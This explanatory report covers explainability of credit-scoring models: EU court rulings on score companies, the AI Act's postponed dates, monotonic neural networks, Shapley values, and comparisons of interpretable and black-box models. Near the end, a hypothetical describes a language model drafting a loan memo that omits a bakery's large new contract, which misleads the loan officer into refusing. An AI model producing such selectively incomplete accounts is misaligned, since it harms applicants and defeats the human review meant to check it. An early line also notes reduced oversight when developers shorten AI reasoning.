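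If the model is hard to follow, the bank must use explanation tools to measure how much each risk factor contributes to individual estimates and across the whole portfolio. Validators must review these tools at least once a year. The ECB shares the CFPB's earlier worry about post hoc explanations, and responds by treating the explanation tools as something that can also fail and needs testing.

More complex models also create other work for banks. Internal auditors are expected to include in their annual plan an in-depth examination of highly complex models and of dynamic models, which update themselves as new data arrive. A bank must prevent a dynamic model from making major changes automatically, and must notice when small changes add up to a major one. Moving from mostly traditional methods to mostly machine learning normally counts as a material change, so the bank needs approval again.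 Staff who override a model's estimates must understand what drives those estimates, and frequent overrides may be a sign that the model is badly designed.

Under these requirements, a bank can still choose a complex model, but it has to pay for extra validation and audits and show that the gain is real. A developer that shortens an AI model's reasoning to save money faces no comparable requirement to show that the saving is worth the loss of oversight.

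The guide, however, is limited to whether a bank has enough capital, and a model can predict defaults very well while relying on something unfair. Concerns about capital and fairness overlap because banks must also use these models' ratings in their credit decisions. The guide doesn't apply to companies that only sell credit scores, since they don't need capital for loans.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

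Data protection law does apply to those companies. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

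In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Case C-634/21 that a score company isn't exempt from these rules just because it only supplies a number and the bank makes the decision. A German woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method, but refused to reveal how it weighted the data because it considered the weighting a trade secret.

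The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that counting only the lender's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The woman would have to ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

The judgment makes it harder for companies to avoid the rules by having one calculate the score and another decide on the loan. It is less clear whether the rules apply when a lender gives the score moderate weight, or when a loan officer reviews each case but almost always follows the score. The Court left the German court to decide whether national law gave SCHUFA a valid exception. It ruled on when the right to an explanation applies but did not decide what the explanation must contain.

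### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The Court addressed that question in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer because of a poor credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Bauer and colleagues, she later obtained a very good score from Dun & Bradstreet, but she couldn't find out how it had produced the first one. The company relied on an Austrian rule that protects trade secrets.

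The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people couldn't use either to find out how the result was reached. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

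The made-up scorecard from the previous section shows how this differs from an American notice. The applicant scored 110 points and needed 150. One lawful notice would have listed his time in job and time at address, but not what would have led to approval. No single change would have been enough, because he could gain at most 30 points on any factor. But the lender could tell him that he would have scored 160 with no missed payments and less than 30% of his card limits in use.

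It could also tell him that he would have scored 160 after more than five years in the same job and home. Both explanations are true. The first gives him something to work on, although he would have to wait for the missed payment to drop out of the two-year window. The second would have him wait five years, so a lender that wanted to be unhelpful could choose it. The Court didn't say how to choose between true explanations, and a model with hundreds of variables would have far more of them.

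The Court ruled out any general exemption for trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the individual's and decides how much the individual may see. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority.

The company may therefore keep its formula from the public, but it can't stop an outsider from comparing its explanation with the formula. Bauer and colleagues think disclosure could in principle extend even to the values a model has learned, if these helped the person understand the result. They also point out that what a lender tells a customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long, which may discourage lenders from using very opaque models.

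The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further for consumer loans. When a lender assesses an applicant with automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask a person at the lender for a clear explanation, including the logic and risks involved. The applicant can also give their own view and ask for a review of the decision. Member states had until 20 November 2026 to start applying these rules.

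### The AI Act and its postponed dates

The EU AI Act treats most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, notes that the high-risk category includes systems for judging a person's creditworthiness or setting their credit score, but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, prepare technical documentation and design it to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. For credit scoring, the developer assesses its own compliance and needs no outside approval. The lender that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it, tell applicants that it is in use and assess in advance how it may affect their fundamental rights. A bank that builds its own scoring model has both sets of duties.

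Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when a lender relies on a high-risk system for a decision that seriously affects them. The lender must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the person asks. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, this right doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer made the final decision but relied on a score. Bauer and colleagues suggest reading it as a fallback for cases that data protection law might miss.

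Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date for credit scoring is 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on developers and lenders, so it is debatable whether the delay covers it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and lenders will probably assume that no system counts as high-risk until the new date.

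Even then, older systems may be exempt. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period that generally lets private lenders keep using systems already on the market until they significantly change the design. That gives a lender a reason to introduce a new scoring model in November 2027 instead of January 2028. Lenders regularly refit their models on recent data, and disputes seem likely over whether a refit counts as such a change.

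### Who can check the explanation

The rules give different people different parts of the picture:

| Rule | What the lender or score company must produce | Who reads it | Who can check it against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US refusal notice (Regulation B) | The principal reasons for one refusal | The applicant | Examiners, or a court if someone sues |
| US model guidance, 2026 | Nothing binding; it recommends testing, validation and documentation | Bank staff and examiners | Bank validators and examiners |
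| OCC framework for generative AI | Nothing new | Examiners use it to plan their questions | Examiners |
| ECB guide | Evidence that complexity is justified, full documentation and tested explanation tools | Validators, auditors and the ECB | Validators, auditors and the ECB |
| GDPR, after the two judgments | On request, an explanation of how the company used the person's data | The person scored | A data protection authority or a court |
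| AI Act, from December 2027 | Technical documentation and logs, plus an explanation on request | Supervisors and the person affected | Mainly financial supervisors |

Bank supervisors have the most access to credit models, but they usually look at a model's behaviour over thousands of loans. An error that affects a few people, such as the first score in the Dun & Bradstreet case, could pass all their tests. The borrower is likely to notice that kind of error but can't see the model. A data protection authority or court that orders disclosure can compare the explanation of one person's score with the calculation behind it, which neither supervisors nor borrowers usually do.

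This check happens only if somebody complains and pursues the complaint. The Austrian customer had to take a dispute about a €10 phone contract to the EU's highest court, and most people would have gone to another phone company instead. Bauer and colleagues propose an independent intermediary that would prepare explanations for borrowers, so that they wouldn't have to rely on the score company's own account. They regard explanations as a public good, but it is unclear who would pay for them. A score company has little reason to, because a good explanation mostly benefits the borrower and may help competitors copy its model.

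## How lenders and score makers built models that could give reasons

To meet the duty to give reasons, some American lenders kept the simple scorecard and used machine learning to improve it. Others adopted more complex models and either restricted what those models could learn or calculated the reasons separately. Card-fraud departments had no comparable duty to their customers, and some were using neural networks by 1992.

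### Why the scorecard lasted

Reason codes are standard phrases that name what lowered a score. They take almost no work to produce from a scorecard, because the lender already has the applicant's points for each factor and a clerk could work out the largest shortfalls by hand.

A scorecard is also easy to validate. The made-up example from earlier has four factors with three bands each, so a validator has 12 numbers to check against past borrowers' default rates. If people with one missed payment now default as often as people with two, she can see which number needs changing. With a model that has thousands of adjustable numbers, she might see that its predictions were wrong without knowing what to correct.

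Broad bands help keep the results stable. An applicant whose card use rises from 31% to 69% of his limits still gets the same points. This throws away information, since the two levels are probably not equally risky. But it also means that a small reporting error rarely changes a decision, unless the applicant is near the edge of a band. Broad bands also keep the scorecard from fitting narrow patterns that held only for the borrowers in the original sample.

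A lender would value all of this even if it never had to explain a refusal. The scorecard's survival is therefore weak evidence about the law's effect.

### Machine learning as a way to improve a scorecard

The main weakness of a scorecard is that it adds up factors separately. Suppose a lender's records show these default rates:

| | Low card use | High card use |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 4% | 6% |
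| Missed payment | 10% | 20% |

High card use alone adds two percentage points to the risk, and a missed payment alone adds six. Adding both to the starting 4% gives 12%, well below the true 20%. (Real scorecards usually add points on a logarithmic scale, which would give 14.5%.)

A machine-learning program can search a large set of records for combinations like this one. The developer can then give points for the combination, or build separate scorecards for people with and without a missed payment. The final model still only adds up points. But 100 factors form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody could follow a scorecard that included more than a small selection of them.

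The trade publication CIO Dive reports that FICO, which makes the best-known American credit score, uses AI to group similar customers and then to build more accurate scorecards. It also reports that VantageScore, a rival owned by the three national credit bureaus, uses machine learning to assess risk and to score "credit invisible" people whom other scores may miss. Both accounts are brief and based on what the companies say about their own products. A company can truthfully say it uses machine learning whether the technique calculates the score or only helped choose what went into a scorecard.

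### Forcing a model to move in one direction

Equifax, one of those bureaus, took a different approach. In March 2018 it launched NeuroDecision, a credit-scoring system built on a neural network. Equifax (2018) called it the first "regulatory-compliant" machine-learning system of its kind. Equifax's *Summer of AI* describes many meetings between its data scientists and the Federal Reserve, the CFPB and other agencies, but those meetings don't show that the agencies approved the system.

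In an ordinary neural network, the same fact can help one applicant and hurt another. *Explainable AI in practice* (Miller, 2020) contrasts this with a scorecard that gives every applicant 40, 60 or 75 points, depending on which of three successive bands they fall in. A neural network could lower an applicant's score because she paid off more of her debt, and the lender would then have to give that as a reason for refusing her.

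A small network shows how Equifax prevents this. Each input $x_i$ feeds several intermediate units. Unit $j$ calculates a weighted sum $z_j$ of the inputs, using the weight $w_{ji}$ for input $i$, and passes it through a function $\sigma$ that always rises. The score is the sum of the units' outputs, each multiplied by a second weight $v_j$. The effect on the score of a small increase in one input is

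$$\frac{\partial\,\text{score}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j v_j\, w_{ji}\, \sigma'(z_j)$$

Since $\sigma'$ is always positive, the score cannot fall when $x_i$ rises if no product $v_j w_{ji}$ is negative. Each product corresponds to a path from the input to the score. Suppose income has two paths, with products of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.3 × −0.6 = −0.18. For some applicants, the negative path could outweigh the positive one, so a higher income would lower their score. Miller explains that Equifax eliminates the negative paths. The patent *Machine-learning techniques for monotonic neural networks* (2020) describes another method, which adds a term for the one-directional rule to the quantity that training optimises.

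With the direction fixed, the best value of each factor is the same for everyone. The lender can rerun the model with one factor at its best value and the rest unchanged, and see how much the score improves. *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) calls this improvement "points below maximum". The refused applicant in the earlier scorecard example was 30 points below the maximum on missed payments, 30 below on time in job, and 20 below on each of the other two factors. Missed payments and time in job would therefore be his two reasons, as they were in the comparison with all applicants.

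Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2024) claims that such models are fully explainable without approximation, and notes that free software offers the same kind of constraint. FICO makes similar models. Its *Trusted AI* gives the example that paying a larger share of a balance should improve the score.

The claim of full explainability is too strong if it means a person could follow the calculation. The constraint fixes the direction of each effect but not its size. In the table of default rates, each factor always raises the risk. For a borrower with both problems, removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 14 points, and reducing her card use lowers it by 10. Doing both lowers it by 16 points, not 24, so she could misjudge the combined effect even from a correct list of single changes.

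The developer also has to choose the direction in advance, and the choice may be wrong. Someone who never uses a credit card might be a worse risk than someone who uses one a little and repays on time, and a model that always treats lower use as better can't represent that. Still, the approach fits what Kesari and Verstraete describe as an American preference for intuitive factors.

### Calculating reasons with Shapley values

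A lender that doesn't want to restrict its model can calculate the reasons after the decision. A popular method comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. For a credit model, the members are the factors, and the winnings are the difference between the model's predictions for the applicant and for a comparison applicant.

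Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ factors, and let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when the factors in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the comparison applicant's. The Shapley value of factor $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when factor $i$ is added to the factors already in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those factors come before $i$. The formula averages this change over every possible ordering of the factors.

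With two factors there are only two orders. Take an applicant with a missed payment and high card use, and compare her with someone who has neither:

| Order | Effect of missed payment | Effect of high card use |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 4% to 10%: 6 points | 10% to 20%: 10 points |
| Card use first | 6% to 20%: 14 points | 4% to 6%: 2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 points | 6 points |

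The two values add up to 16 percentage points, the whole gap between 4% and 20%. The lender would list the missed payment first. The method works on any model, and it divides the extra risk from the combination equally.

A lender that uses Shapley values still chooses which applicants to compare against. When a model only adds up points, the Shapley values are the applicant's shortfalls from the averages the lender chose. Switching from all applicants to those just above the cut-off would therefore change the refused man's reasons exactly as it did before.

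Overlapping inputs can also distort the ranking of factors. If a model has three nearly identical measures of card use, a combined effect of 12 points might be split into four points each, and all three would rank below a factor worth five. Lenders can add up the points from related inputs before ranking them, but somebody has to decide which inputs are related.

The number of sets also doubles with each new factor. With 100 factors there are more than $10^{30}$ sets, so programs such as SHAP, the best known, use samples or shortcuts that rely on the structure of certain models. A lender that uses samples sends applicants estimates of its reasons. A lender must also describe each input in words an applicant can understand. The *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026), from the American research group FinRegLab, covers the wording of reasons separately from the methods for generating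 them.

### Upstart's no-action letters

Upstart runs a lending platform that banks use to make personal and car loans, and markets its model as artificial intelligence. In its application for a second no-action letter, Upstart (2020) wrote that the platform used education and employment history as well as credit scores and income. In the first letter, from September 2017, the CFPB's staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart's automated model under ECOA or Regulation B. The Bureau granted the second letter in November 2020. In 2021, according to the CFPB, Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion.

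The 2020 letter required Upstart to report significant changes to its model before making them. On 13 April 2022 the company gave notice that it would add a significant number of variables, and the Bureau asked for more time to review them. Upstart then applied to have the letter expire early, on 30 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022). Upstart said it had to keep its models accurate during a period of significant economic change, according to Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022).

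The Bureau treated the application as a request to end the letter, and ended it on 8 June. By then the Bureau was also less interested in such letters. Banking Dive reports that a month earlier it had called its policy on them ineffective.

Upstart gave up a letter protecting it from fair-lending charges so that it could change its model sooner. The dispute was about how long the review would take, not the reasons in its refusal notices, so the case is better evidence that advance review slows changes than that notices keep models simple. Upstart had to send notices both before and after the letter ended, and its *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* claims that AI improves them. But Upstart sells AI lending, and a model that predicts defaults better doesn't necessarily give more accurate reasons for its decisions.

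### What card fraud can tell us

Fraud detection is a useful comparison because many of the same banks were involved. In 1992, the software company HNC launched Falcon, a neural network that looks for fraudulent card payments. *Building neural networks* describes another that Citigroup began using the same year.

American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*, from 1993, gives results from Mellon Bank seven months after it installed a network from a third company, Nestor:

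| Mellon Bank | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged per day | Up to 1,000 transactions | About 400 accounts |
| Calls to customers per day | About 150 | About 120 |
| Frauds found | One a week | Four a day |

Based on a seven-day week, staff had made about 1,050 calls for every fraud they found, and now made 30 for each one. These are the bank's own figures, but other banks evidently found Falcon attractive too. Within a few years, 16 of the world's 25 largest card issuers used it, according to American Banker's *HNC Updates Falcon Card Fraud System*.

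Regulation B generally doesn't count a declined card purchase as adverse action, so the bank doesn't have to send the customer its reasons. The bank does have to give reasons for refusing a new credit application, even if it suspects fraud.

Fraud departments wanted reasons even though the law didn't require them. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes the Reason Reporter, a feature that gave analysts reasons for Falcon's scores to help them decide what to do. So it was possible to get some kind of reason out of a neural network without a legal duty to do so. But an analyst who gets a misleading reason can phone the customer and discover the mistake within minutes, while a rejected borrower may never discover it. A lender that gives a borrower a misleading reason has also broken the law.

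Other differences also favoured neural networks in fraud detection. Investigators could often learn from a phone call whether a payment was fraudulent, while lenders wait months or years to see who defaults and never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. Fraud models also had plenty of examples to learn from. Machine Learning Times reports that a small group of banks pooled their data to build Falcon, which was examining nearly 25 million accounts by the time of the Mellon article.

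Speed mattered too, because a thief can empty an account while a person is still reviewing the first suspicious payment. A false alarm did relatively little harm if it led only to a phone call, but more if the bank blocked the card. At Mellon, an account had typically stayed blocked for 11 days before an investigator took the case, and the new system cut this to two days.

The most important difference between fraud detection and lending was probably the system a neural network had to beat. Mellon's old fraud system flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day, which would catch a family on holiday. A neural network could easily improve on that rule. In lending, it had to beat a scorecard that statisticians had already fitted to past defaults, so there was much less room for improvement. HNC charged between $250,000 and $2 million for Falcon, and its marketing manager and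 bank officials said such systems usually paid for themselves within a year. A small improvement on a good scorecard might not have justified a similar expense, even if lenders had no duty to explain their decisions.

### How many lenders use machine learning now

By 2026, AI had become almost as common in lending as in fraud detection, at least in surveys. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 57% of firms were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, and 54% for credit risk modelling. The survey covered 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions worldwide. Newer companies are over-represented, and a firm with one small pilot counts the same as a bank that uses AI for every loan.

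Fintech News Switzerland reports a higher figure from a survey of nearly 1,200 senior managers in finance and telecoms. About two-thirds said they already used machine learning in live decisions, and another quarter were experimenting with it. But Experian, which sells credit data and software, commissioned the survey, and it covered Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific. Neither survey shows what share of American loan decisions depend on a model too complex to follow.

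Some lenders now use models far more complex than scorecards. Affirm, which lends to shoppers at checkout, uses a transformer that learns from the order and timing of events in a person's credit history. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that the model is in use in the United States and approves some people whom Affirm's earlier models would have refused. Parafin, which finances small businesses, replaced 28 separate models with one transformer that forecasts a business's revenue over the next 12 months, according to Parafin's *ParaFormer*.

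These companies use the same basic design as a chatbot but train it on payments or credit records instead of ordinary writing. The models don't produce a chain of thought that a loan officer could read.

### Law, habit or small gains

The clearest testimony that having to explain decisions still holds lenders back comes from Plaid's *Customer Q&A*, an interview with people from Affirm, FICO and the consultancy 2nd Order Solutions. One speaker, Raza, calls explainability "the biggest bottleneck" and says that transformers are clearly better but "not ready for a lot of adverse-actionable use cases". This is one person's view, but it suggests that lenders care about more than accuracy.

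The interview also suggests that a lender could reduce the problem by refusing people with a traditional model, then using a transformer to look for refused applicants worth approving. Applicants don't need an explanation when they get the loan they asked for, but the lender still has to explain the remaining refusals. Because the transformer could have reversed those refusals, reasons from the traditional model alone might not be enough.

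Chime's *From Tabular to Transformers* provides evidence on the other side. Chime, an American financial technology company, had used gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, to predict loan defaults, fraud, merchant risk and which customers would move their direct deposits elsewhere. It has since moved all four predictions to the same transformer design. A company doesn't have to give customers reasons for predicting that they will leave, yet Chime used the same kind of model for that as for lending. The duty to explain refusals evidently didn't keep Chime's loan-default model simple in recent years, though it may still have affected how Chime uses that model in decisions.

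Habit is the hardest explanation to test. Mortgage investors base their requirements on particular credit scores, so a lender that develops a better model may still need the old score to sell its loans. Lenders' staff know how to validate scorecards, and examiners know how to read them. Such habits can begin with a legal requirement and persist for other reasons.

There is good evidence that the duty to give reasons changed the design of some complex models. Equifax designed its neural network to produce reasons, and removing negative paths would make little sense if the company only wanted to predict defaults. There is much weaker evidence that lenders would have given up scorecards in the 1990s if the law had let them. Better data and cheaper computing have since made complex models more attractive, so their recent spread doesn't settle what limited their use 30 years ago.

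A better comparison would keep the lender and the type of decision the same and vary only the duty to explain. For instance, a card company that raises some customers' limits without being asked doesn't have to tell the others why it didn't raise theirs. If lenders used complex models for these increases years before they used them on applications, with similar data and similar gains in accuracy, the law would look like a major cause. It would look like a minor one if lenders adopted the models for both at about the same time.

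### Language models in the loan office

PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that AI tools now also score business borrowers and draft loan memos before a request reaches the bankers who decide, often at banks that haven't updated their own rules. Drafting a memo is a much smaller step than letting a language model refuse consumers by itself. In the Cambridge survey, 71% of firms had adopted generative AI to some degree, but the most common uses of AI were internal, such as automating processes and writing software.

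A draft written by a language model can still influence the decision. Suppose the model reads a bakery's accounts and writes a memo that stresses falling sales but leaves out a large new contract. The loan officer refuses the loan because of falling sales and gives that as the reason. Her notice could be accurate even though the memo misled her. Someone would have to compare the memo with the accounts to find the omission, and the bank had hoped to avoid that work by using the model.

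## Tests of interpretable credit models and of explanations for complex ones

A lender that replaces a scorecard with a complex model expects to predict defaults better and to be able to explain its refusals. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, doubts that it will reliably get either benefit. Tests on credit data suggest that the choice of algorithm matters less than many people assume, but a model restricted to a handful of variables can approve many more people who go on to default.

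### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. A common way to explain one is to build a second, simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model can't match the original for every applicant, because if it did, the lender wouldn't need the original. If the two agree for 90% of applicants, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is wrong.

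An imitation can also reach the right answers for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the American data, so a fairly accurate imitation could use race instead, and its explanation for a predicted arrest would be that the person is black. A similar error in lending would put a false reason in an adverse action notice.

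This argument is weaker against Shapley values, which a lender calculates from the real model's predictions. But Rudin also objects that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much. An applicant who reads "Card use: 6 points" can't tell how the model uses that factor, or whether it would count as heavily against another applicant.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She argues that when data consist of meaningful measurements, as credit records do, simple and complex methods often perform about equally well once the data are properly prepared. Being able to read the model helps with that preparation. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting problems in the records.

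Complexity can introduce mistakes too. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. According to Rudin, three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does. She concedes that there is no obvious way to make money from these rules.

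### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO gave researchers anonymised records of about 10,000 homeowners who had applied for home-equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against their house as they need the money. Each record had 23 features from credit bureau data. FICO asked the researchers to predict whether each borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years of opening the account, which about half of them did. For some features, FICO also required that the predicted risk only rise or only fall as the feature's value increased.

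According to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, the competition's goal was to build a complicated black box and explain it, and one team broke the rules by submitting a model that needed no separate explanation. FICO describes the task more neutrally, as building models that were both accurate and explainable. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) presents that team's entry. Several team members, including Rudin, worked at Duke.

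Their model is a set of ten small scorecards, each covering a group of related features such as late payments or the length of the applicant's credit history. A feature earns points according to the band it falls in. For example, one feature is an "external risk estimate", a ready-made summary of other risk markers. An estimate below 64 adds 1.799 points of risk, and one above 80 takes off 1.094. The model adds up the points $f_p$ within group $k$ and converts the total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities in the same way:

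$$r_k = \sigma\Bigl(b_k + \sum_{p \in k} f_p(x_p)\Bigr) \qquad\qquad r = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k\, r_k\Bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, the $b$ terms are constants, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each group. Training keeps the weights from going negative, so a higher risk in one group cannot lower the final result. The team put the whole calculation on a website where anybody could change the inputs and follow the effect.

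To explain a refusal, the team takes the two groups of factors that add most to the risk and lists the two largest factors in each. For one sample applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, two of the four listed reasons concern late payments. The other two are an average account age of 48 months or less and an average account age of 69 months or less, which are effectively the same reason. The method also leaves out any factor outside the top two groups, however large. So an interpretable model still needs a sensible rule for choosing reasons, although anyone who doubts the list can check it against the full calculation.

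### How the Duke model compared with black boxes

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) give a fuller comparison in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. They split the records into ten parts and tested each model on each part after training it on the other nine. One of their three measures was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who repaid. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

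They tested the standard methods twice, once on the original features and once after sorting each feature into the bands that their own model uses:

| Model | AUC, original features | AUC, banded features |
|---|---|---|
| Duke model, ten groups | – | 0.806 |
| Same design with a single group | – | 0.805 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Neural network, two layers | 0.750 | 0.800 |
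| Random forest | 0.744 | 0.757 |

The Duke model ranks six more pairs in every thousand correctly than the best XGBoost model. That difference is too small to show that the Duke model is better, but there is no sign that it is worse. Sorting the features into bands helped XGBoost rank 18 more pairs per thousand correctly, three times the gap between the two models. This fits Rudin's view that preparing the data matters more than the algorithm.

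The second row shows that a single large scorecard did almost exactly as well as the more elaborate design of ten small ones. The ten groups make the model easier to explore, but a lender that already had a carefully built scorecard would have gained very little accuracy from using them.

FICO named winners from IBM, Duke and New York University, and gave the Duke team a FICO Recognition Award. The top score in FICO's evaluation depended on how useful a team's explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but couldn't see the model's prediction, and on how long that person took to go through them. This is a reasonable test of whether an expert can use an explanation, but weak evidence of whether a homeowner who was denied credit could.

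### A larger dataset

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, used about 300,000 credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. From the 518 variables in each file, they predicted whether the person would default within two years. About 15% of the people did. The researchers kept a fifth of the files for testing.

They also report mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. If a model gives a borrower a 90% chance of repaying and she defaults, her squared error is 0.9² = 0.81. Giving everyone the average probability would produce a mean squared error of about 0.13.

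| Model | Variables | AUC | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 518 | 0.867 | 0.0934 |
| Logistic regression | 518 | 0.863 | 0.0955 |
| Linear regression | 518 | 0.860 | 0.0959 |
| Logistic regression on a commercial credit score | 1 | 0.843 | 0.1031 |
| Linear regression | 5 | – | 0.1103 |

Restricting the model to five variables did serious damage. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 applicants would default, close to the rate in the study, and the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying. In good economic conditions, Blattner and colleagues found that the five-variable model approved 63.2% of eventual defaulters and 88.2% of those who would repay. The boosted trees approved 53.4% and 89.7%:

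| Of 10,000 applicants | Five variables | Boosted trees, 518 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repay | 7,500 | 7,624 |
| Approved and default | 947 | 801 |
| Default rate among those approved | 11.2% | 9.5% |

With the complex model, a lender makes about 150 fewer bad loans and 120 more good ones. Both changes would help the lender, and the additional good loans would go to people it would otherwise have wrongly refused.

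But most of that gain probably comes from the extra variables. Increasing the number of variables in an ordinary linear regression from five to 518 removes about 85% of the difference in squared error between the bottom and top rows of the first table, and replacing the regression with boosted trees removes the rest. The five-variable model is also a weak baseline, since it predicts less accurately than a commercial credit score that any lender can buy.

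This is only a partial defense of the simple model, because nobody can take in a regression with 518 coefficients at once. But it does mean the study measures the loss from using very few variables, which is larger than the loss from choosing an interpretable form. Blattner and colleagues repeated their main comparison with ten and twenty variables and report that their conclusions held. They didn't test anything like the Duke model, which combines a moderate number of variables with carefully chosen bands.

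### Why a small public dataset may hide a gap

With 10,000 records, each test in the Duke comparison covered about 1,000 people. The model's AUC varied between tests with a standard deviation of 0.025. Dividing by the square root of ten gives a rough uncertainty of 0.008 for the average. The gap between boosted trees and logistic regression in the larger study was only 0.005, so FICO's dataset could easily have missed a difference of that size. (The comparison is somewhat better than this suggests, because every model faced the same people and some of the luck cancels out.)

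Complex models get their advantage partly from finding combinations of variables that matter together. FICO's 23 features form 253 pairs, whereas 518 variables form almost 134,000. A complex model therefore has less to find in the smaller set, and it also has fewer examples to learn from. The external risk estimate leaves even less to find because it already combines several risk markers into one number.

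FICO's applicants were also unusual because they had been screened in advance as being at risk of default, and the data didn't include the screening rule. A model that is good at separating risky borrowers from very risky ones might rank differently against other models on ordinary applicants. These limitations make a tie on this dataset weak evidence of a tie at a bank with millions of customers, though they don't show that a complex model would have won with more data.

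### One decision, several explanations

Explanation methods can disagree even when all of them work correctly. For example, a made-up model might start everyone at a 5% risk of default and add 2 percentage points for each recent credit application. It adds nothing for card use up to 40% of the limit, an amount that rises steadily from 0 to 12 points between 40% and 80%, and 12 points above that. An applicant who uses 95% of her limit and has made three recent applications has a risk of 5 + 12 + 6 = 23%.

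One lender might compare an applicant who uses 95% of her card limit with someone who uses 30% of his and has made no credit applications. It would find that her card use added 12 points and her applications 6, so it would give card use as the main reason for her score. Another lender might test small changes to her details. Lowering her card use to 90% makes no difference, while one fewer application removes 2 points, so this lender would give the applications as the only reason. Both lenders have described the model correctly. A plot of the card-use curve would have shown her the 12-point rise between 30% and 95% and the flat stretch between 90% and 95%.

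Explanation methods that look at small changes are common. The main example in Babic and Cohen (2023), *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, is LIME, which fits a simple model, typically a straight line, to a complex model's predictions for cases similar to the applicant's. Someone has to choose which cases count as similar, how to measure the simple model's errors and how simple it must be. Mathematics doesn't settle these choices, and different choices can produce different reasons for the same decision.

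They illustrate the problem with an imaginary law school that uses a neural network to admit students based on their college grades and admission test scores. The boundary between admission and rejection is a curve. The school explains each rejection with a straight line that fits the curve near that student. One rejected student has strong grades and a weak test score, and another has the reverse. Each gets a line that accounts for her own rejection, but under either student's line the school would have admitted the other. If they compare explanations, they will both conclude that the school has misled them.

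This case is invented, so it shows that such contradictions are possible but not how often real lenders produce them. Blattner and colleagues cite computer science experiments, including *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, which found that simple explanations can fail to reveal important parts of a model's behaviour.

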